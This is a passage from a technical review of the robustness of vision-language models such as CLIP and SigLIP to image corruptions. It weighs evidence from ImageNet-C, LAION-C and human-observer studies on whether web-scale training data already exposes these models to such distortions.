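The comparison is also unlikely to measure the effect of training with QuickGELU. Koddenbrock and colleagues state that OpenAI trained all the variants on the same data, but OpenAI used QuickGELU in its CLIP models from the start, so there is no OpenAI ViT-L/14 trained with ordinary GELU to serve as a baseline. The QuickGELU variant may have come from another group that kept OpenAI's activation function but trained on different data, as with MetaCLIP and DFN. Alternatively, both variants may be the same OpenAI model, with the baseline run using the wrong activation function, which lowers accuracy because the weights were trained with QuickGELU.

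*Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, a follow-up by Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, gives some support to the first explanation. It compared ViT-L/14 models trained on OpenAI's data, LAION-400M, MetaCLIP, CommonPool, DataComp and DFN-2B. Models trained on curated data generally had higher clean accuracy and lower mCE, and the LAION-400M model did particularly badly on medical images. OpenAI's model was often weaker than the others but came first on pictures of people. In the 2025 results, people were also the only field where the baseline beat the QuickGELU variant, which we would expect if the baseline was OpenAI's model and the variant was trained on a curated set.

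Other details suggest the second explanation, that the QuickGELU variant was OpenAI's model. Koddenbrock and colleagues compared CLIP with two other model families in 2025 and described their CLIP model as OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Its clean accuracy matches that of the QuickGELU variant in five of the six fields and is close in the sixth. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but QuickGELU isn't a cause of robustness under either one.

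The follow-up's ranking of datasets is easier to use than the activation result because all its models share a backbone. But Koddenbrock and colleagues group MetaCLIP with LAION-400M as minimally filtered web data, whereas Tu and colleagues count MetaCLIP as curated. A general claim that curated data reduces corruption error therefore depends partly on how MetaCLIP is classified.

### Newer encoders

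Google introduced SigLIP in 2023 and trained it on WebLI, its own collection of web images. SigLIP replaces CLIP's multiple-choice training task with a separate yes-or-no question for every pairing of an image and a caption. Hwang and colleagues tested the ViT-B/16 version zero-shot. It scored 76.1% on clean images, the highest among their zero-shot models, and 47.1% on ImageNet-C. Corruption divides its odds of a correct answer by 3.6, compared with 3.1 for the LAION-2B model with the same backbone. With the LAION-2B model's ratio, it would have scored 50.5% on ImageNet-C. SigLIP beats that model by 9.6 points on ImageNet-R and 11.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, so a large further gain on drawings and paintings came with a smaller gain on corruptions than clean accuracy predicts.

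SigLIP 2 (2025) scores 47.2% on ImageNet-C in the same tests, practically the same as its predecessor. Its clean accuracy is only 69.7%, although Google presents it as the more accurate of the two, so prompts or software settings that did not suit the model may have lowered the score. The two scores give a factor of 2.6, which would make SigLIP 2 unusually robust, but this is hard to trust because the same fault could have affected the corrupted score.

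SigLIP also does worse than CLIP under the corruptions in DeepBench, though the models Koddenbrock and colleagues compared differ in size as well as training. Its mCE ranges from 1.09 on driving images to 3.42 on medical ones. The medical result mostly reflects SigLIP's clean accuracy of 59%, compared with 97% for CLIP. The driving result is more informative because SigLIP is 6 points more accurate than CLIP on clean driving images but still makes more errors on corrupted ones.

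Linear-probe scores should not appear in the same ranking as zero-shot scores, because a linear probe is a classifier trained with labels on a frozen encoder's features. Fitting one to OpenAI's best CLIP model raised clean accuracy by 9.2 points, so a new encoder with a linear probe could appear to beat a zero-shot CLIP model on ImageNet-C only because of the labels.

Many newer encoders are used in systems that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench*, a 2026 benchmark, measures how corruptions affect such systems on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. Even mild glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average. Resizing and geometric distortions such as elastic stretching caused the largest drops, of up to 34 points, while severe changes of colour or lighting often lowered accuracy less. These scores also depend on the language model that answers the questions, so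 they are not comparable with zero-shot accuracy. However, glass blur and elastic stretching were also the two corruptions on which a larger CLIP ResNet improved least.

All these comparisons assume that ImageNet-C's corruptions are equally unfamiliar to every model, but larger web datasets probably contain more images with similar corruptions. Because of this concern, Li et al. designed the distortions in *LAION-C* to be new even to models trained at web scale.

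## Whether ImageNet-C corruptions are still new to web-trained models

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP was less accurate than standard models on synthetic shifts, and they suspect that its pretraining data lacked such images. Li et al., however, argued in 2025 that web images already include plenty of blur, noise and compression, and that CLIP may therefore do well on older robustness tests because it has seen similar images before, rather than because it copes well with new conditions.

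The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Wang et al. were explaining zero-shot results on synthetic shifts, whereas Li et al. were referring to the older tests in general, including natural shifts. The datasets also differ, because OpenAI's training data are private and Li et al. looked for corrupted images in LAION-400M instead. This probably matters little, since Hwang et al. found that models trained on the two datasets had similar accuracy on ImageNet-C.

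Exposure is also a matter of degree, so both groups could be partly right. A web dataset could contain millions of slightly blurred photographs but very few as blurred as those at ImageNet-C's highest severity.

### The LAION-C benchmark

LAION-C has six artificial distortions. Li et al. applied each one at five intensities to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which gave 131,040 images.

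- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the image with a piece of another photograph that has a similar average colour.
- Glitched moves random rectangles sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short line segments, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
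- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs at random positions.
- Luminance checkerboard divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and changes the brightness of the squares in a checkerboard pattern.

The test uses 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people can take it too. A model's score for a broad class is the average of its probabilities for the ImageNet classes within it. A random guess is right 6.25% of the time.

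Li et al. tested 58 models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in total. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to pick one of 16 icons. The practice rounds used other distortions so that participants couldn't get used to those in the test. The next table gives some of the scores in per cent, averaged over all distortions and intensities.

| Model or observer | Main pretraining data | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C |
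|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 30 million images | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| Best human observer | none | none | 55.2 |
| BEiT-v2 large | ImageNet | 87.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| Average human observer | none | none | 47.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 85.4 | 36.4 |
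| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 |

The developers fine-tuned all three CLIP models on labelled images, first from a larger ImageNet collection and then from the usual 1,000 classes, so none of the CLIP scores is a zero-shot result. Hwang and colleagues found that fine-tuning could greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy on corrupted images. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how zero-shot CLIP would do on LAION-C.

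The LAION-C scores also don't show clearly whether web pretraining helps. The CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 10.7 points lower than the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, although their clean accuracy is almost the same. However, these models differ in patch size and augmentation as well as data. Among the large models, the CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 10.1 points higher than BEiT-v2. BEiT-v2 trained only on ImageNet photographs, but it learned by predicting features derived from a CLIP model, so it benefited indirectly from web data.

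### Matching images in LAION

Li et al. give three arguments that ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar to web-trained models and that LAION-C's distortions are less so. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar-looking images for all four families (noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions).

This shows that LAION contains such images, but not how common they are. LAION-2B, the English-language part of *LAION-5B*, has 2.32 billion pairs. A corruption that affected one image in 100,000 would appear in about 23,000 pairs, so a search could easily find good examples even if the corruption were too rare to affect training.

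The matches may also be milder than the test images. JPEG files are common on the web, yet JPEG compression is the corruption on which CLIP falls furthest behind standard models on average. Standard models are also trained on ordinary JPEG files, because ImageNet's photographs are stored that way. The test depends on exposure to very heavy compression, and finding a few examples does not measure how much of it the training data contains.

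A text search could also miss most of the corrupted images, because people rarely mention noise or compression in a caption. Udandarao, Burg and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models*, provide some indirect evidence about this. They altered pictures of animals in 27 ways and tested whether 39 vision-language models could pick the right description of the alteration, such as "A blurred image of an animal." They scored each alteration by its informedness:

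$$I_k=\text{true positive rate}_k-\text{false positive rate}_k.$$

For noise, the score is the share of noisy images that the model calls noisy, minus the share of other images that it calls noisy. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The best CLIP-type model averaged 0.47 on a set made from generated pictures and 0.50 on one made from real photographs. The models averaged 0.89 at naming the animal. They were fairly good at identifying sketches and cartoons but poor at identifying Gaussian noise and contrast changes.

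This difference may come from the captions. If captions often contain the word "sketch", CLIP has to detect sketches to match images with captions, but if captions never mention noise, it does better by ignoring the noise and encoding the object. Poor scores at naming noise could therefore mean that the training data had few noisy images, or that it had many whose captions didn't mention the noise. Only in the second case would CLIP have learned from the data to recognise objects despite noise.

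A model can also handle an alteration well without being able to name it. The models in this test were bad at identifying changes of contrast, but low contrast is one of the corruptions on which CLIP falls behind standard models the least. Udandarao and colleagues report that how well models identify particular alterations is related to the structure of the pretraining data. They also improved identification by fine-tuning on captions that mention the alteration. Both findings are about naming the alteration, which is a different task from recognising an object in the altered image.

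### Why a harder test need not be a newer one

The second argument is based on difficulty. Li et al. made a version of ImageNet-C with LAION-C's 16 classes and found that models did much better on it than on LAION-C. They reason that if web-trained models do much better on one test than on another, the harder test is probably further from their training data.

But a distortion can also be hard because it hides the object. Li et al. estimate that the geometric shapes cover 62% of the object at the lowest intensity and 93% at the highest. They also set the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance. Much of LAION-C's difficulty was therefore a design choice. Making ImageNet-C's blur strong enough would also reduce models to chance, without making blur any less familiar.

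The luminance checkerboard is the opposite case. It is probably new to the models, since Li et al. designed it to be rare on the web, but it is easy for some of them. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 98.6% on it, compared with 53.1% for the average person. Difficulty alone can therefore be a misleading measure of whether a distortion is familiar to a model.

Another experiment by Li et al. gives better evidence of novelty. They fine-tuned the CLIP ViT-H/14 from the table above on over 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. All values are accuracies in per cent.

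| Distortion | Average person | Best person | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Same model, trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The average error fell from about 43% to 12%, so most of the images the model originally got wrong still contained enough information to identify the class. The model had not yet learned to use that information, as we would expect if the distortions were new to it. Li et al. acknowledge that some of the information may come from backgrounds or other accidental cues.

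Li et al. do not report the same experiment on ImageNet-C, which would be a useful comparison. If CLIP had already learned from many noisy and blurred images, training it on more of them should help much less than training on LAION-C's distortions did. However, Bao and colleagues improved CLIP's performance by adapting it to corrupted images, so any earlier exposure had left room for improvement.

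Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the other. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Li et al. found a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between the two sets of scores. Tau is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0.66 means they rank about 83% of pairs in the same order.

If familiarity with the corruptions had greatly inflated the ImageNet-C scores of web-trained models, those models should rank lower on LAION-C. The high agreement between the two rankings suggests that any such effect is limited. However, a single agreement figure for all 40 models can't show whether the remaining disagreements involve web-trained models in particular.

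### The distance between LAION and the test images

For the third argument, Li et al. measured how far each benchmark is from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They ran the images through an encoder, here a ViT-B trained as a CLIP model, and summarised each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. The distance between two sets is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

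The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C is more like typical LAION images in this encoder's features. But FID compares whole datasets, so a small share of corrupted images in a dataset hardly affects it.

Suppose a corruption moves the average features by a distance d, and a share p of the training images has the same corruption. The squared difference between the training and test means is then

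$$(1-p)^2d^2.$$

With p = 1%, or four million corrupted images in LAION-400M, this part of the FID would be only 2% lower than with no corrupted training images. A model might still learn a good deal from four million images, so FID is unsuitable for detecting this kind of exposure.

Computing the FID with a CLIP encoder creates another problem. If mild noise barely changes the encoder's features, the FID will be small whether or not the training data included noisy images. A corruption that the encoder handles poorly will produce unusual features and a large FID. The FID therefore partly measures how well a CLIP model handles each benchmark, which makes it less independent of the difficulty argument than it appears. Repeating the calculation with an encoder trained without web data would be a useful check.

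It is also unclear how much of the distance comes from corruption. Uncorrupted ImageNet photographs would also be some distance from LAION, which contains many drawings, product pictures and images of text. The corruptions would have added most of the 40 if that distance were 10, but very little if it were 35.

### The 2021 comparison with human observers

Before LAION-C, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with people on distorted images. The study tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches and images with different levels of noise, blur or contrast. Participants gave 85,120 answers, choosing from 16 broad categories, as in LAION-C. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern. People had more than ten times as long to look at each LAION-C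 image, so human scores from the two studies are not comparable.

Geirhos and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model and mention no fine-tuning on ImageNet, so their result is closer to the zero-shot case than any in the LAION-C table. CLIP averaged 70.8% over the 17 sets, the third-best score of the 52 models, compared with 66.9% for a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 55.9% for a standard ResNet-50. The averages exclude the easiest level of each distortion and any level at which people scored below 20%, so they leave out the most severe noise and blur.

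The best models were more accurate than people on uniform noise, which adds a random value to every pixel, but people were more robust to low-pass filtering, which blurs an image by removing fine detail. Exposure on the web does not explain this well, since blurred photographs are surely more common there than images with uniform noise. But people also have a lifetime of experience with blur, so the result may reflect human vision as much as the models. Geirhos and colleagues plot CLIP's accuracy at each level of noise and blur, but the only number they publish for it is the 70.8% average over all 17 sets, which should not be taken as a score for either corruption.

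They also thought CLIP was unlikely to have seen many of the exact test distortions during training, such as images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, but likely to have seen greyscale and low-contrast images. CLIP's relatively good results on low contrast in ImageNet-C fit this guess.

Exposure to corrupted images may not be enough by itself. Geirhos and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone did fairly poorly on nearly all the distortions, even though it was trained on the same data as the ViT-B/32, including any corrupted images. Its clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests is only about 3.5 points lower than the ViT-B/32's, which seems too small a difference to explain the poor results. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results depend on a combination of its architecture and its training task.

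They also used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet's training images and trained a standard ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than usual. CLIP's labels could not make up for the limits of ImageNet's images and the ResNet architecture.

#### Exposure to related alterations

The clearest evidence that exposure can improve robustness comes from the 2021 study's tests of SimCLR, which, unlike CLIP, trains without captions. SimCLR did unusually well on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues found that standard models trained with the same random crops, colour changes and blur were just as robust, so the robustness came from these alterations rather than from SimCLR's training task.

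These alterations made models more robust to noise even though none of them adds noise. So a web dataset could help a model with a corruption it does not contain, as long as it contains others that improve robustness in similar ways. This makes it harder to say which corruptions are truly new to a model. It also makes good results weaker evidence of exposure, because a model can score well under impulse noise without having trained on images that contain it.

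#### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Accuracy does not show whether people and models fail on the same images. Both studies measured this with error consistency. If $p_o$ is the share of images that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 60% of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 36% and both be wrong on 16%, so $p_e$ is 0.52. If they actually agree on 64% of images, κ is 0.25. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree as often as chance would predict.

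CLIP had the highest average error consistency with people in the 2021 study, at 0.28, compared with 0.21 for a standard ResNet-50. On LAION-C, the models' values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. These low values suggest that many failures have more to do with how each observer uses the remaining information than with images becoming unrecognisable, which should make people and models fail on largely the same ones.

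Li et al. claim that the best models now match or outperform the best people, but the comparison depends on the distortion. The CLIP ViT-H/14 has a higher average score than the best human observer but is behind on four of the six distortions. It leads overall because it is ahead by about 24 points on each of the other two, the luminance checkerboard and the geometric shapes. Li et al. suggest that models can use parts of the background that remain visible between the shapes or stickers, such as water around a boat. Using the background helps on the test but is different from recognising a mostly hidden object.

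The human average is also a composite, because each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions. The "best human observer" therefore combines the best results of several people.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) evaluates 31 models, including CLIP models trained by OpenAI and others trained on DFN-2B, on 14 of the 2021 distortion sets. Researchers can therefore compare CLIP models trained on differently filtered data, but to link any difference to exposure, they would need to know how many noisy or blurred images each filter let through.

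### Counting and removing corrupted images

None of these studies counts the corrupted images in a pretraining set, and none retrains CLIP without them. Researchers could estimate the number fairly easily by labelling a random sample by hand, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for renditions. In a sample the size of theirs, a corruption present in 0.1% of images would appear about 19 times. Researchers could then train a detector on photographs they had corrupted themselves and use it to search the whole dataset.

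The count should record the severity of each corruption as well as its type, since training on many mildly blurred images may not prepare a model well for severe blur. Even an accurate count would measure only a model's exposure to corruptions, not how much the model benefited from it.

Measuring the benefit of exposure requires retraining. For blur, researchers could train one CLIP model on LAION with the blurred images removed and another with the same number of images removed at random. If exposure matters, the first model should do worse than the second on blurred test images, and the gap should be smaller on clean images and unrelated corruptions. Researchers would have to remove blurred images of every kind of object, since removing only near matches had little effect in the natural-shift experiments.

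In a useful second experiment, researchers could start from a set with very few noisy images, add noise to 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the rest, and train a model on each version. This would show how much exposure is needed to improve accuracy and make the counts for LAION easier to interpret. Testing the same models on LAION-C would show whether the benefit extends to distortions still absent from the training data.

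If Wang et al. are right that CLIP's training data contain few corrupted images, deleting them should change its accuracy on ImageNet-C little, while adding more should raise it considerably. If Li et al. are right that such images are common and that CLIP has learned from them, deleting them should lower its accuracy, and adding more should help much less.
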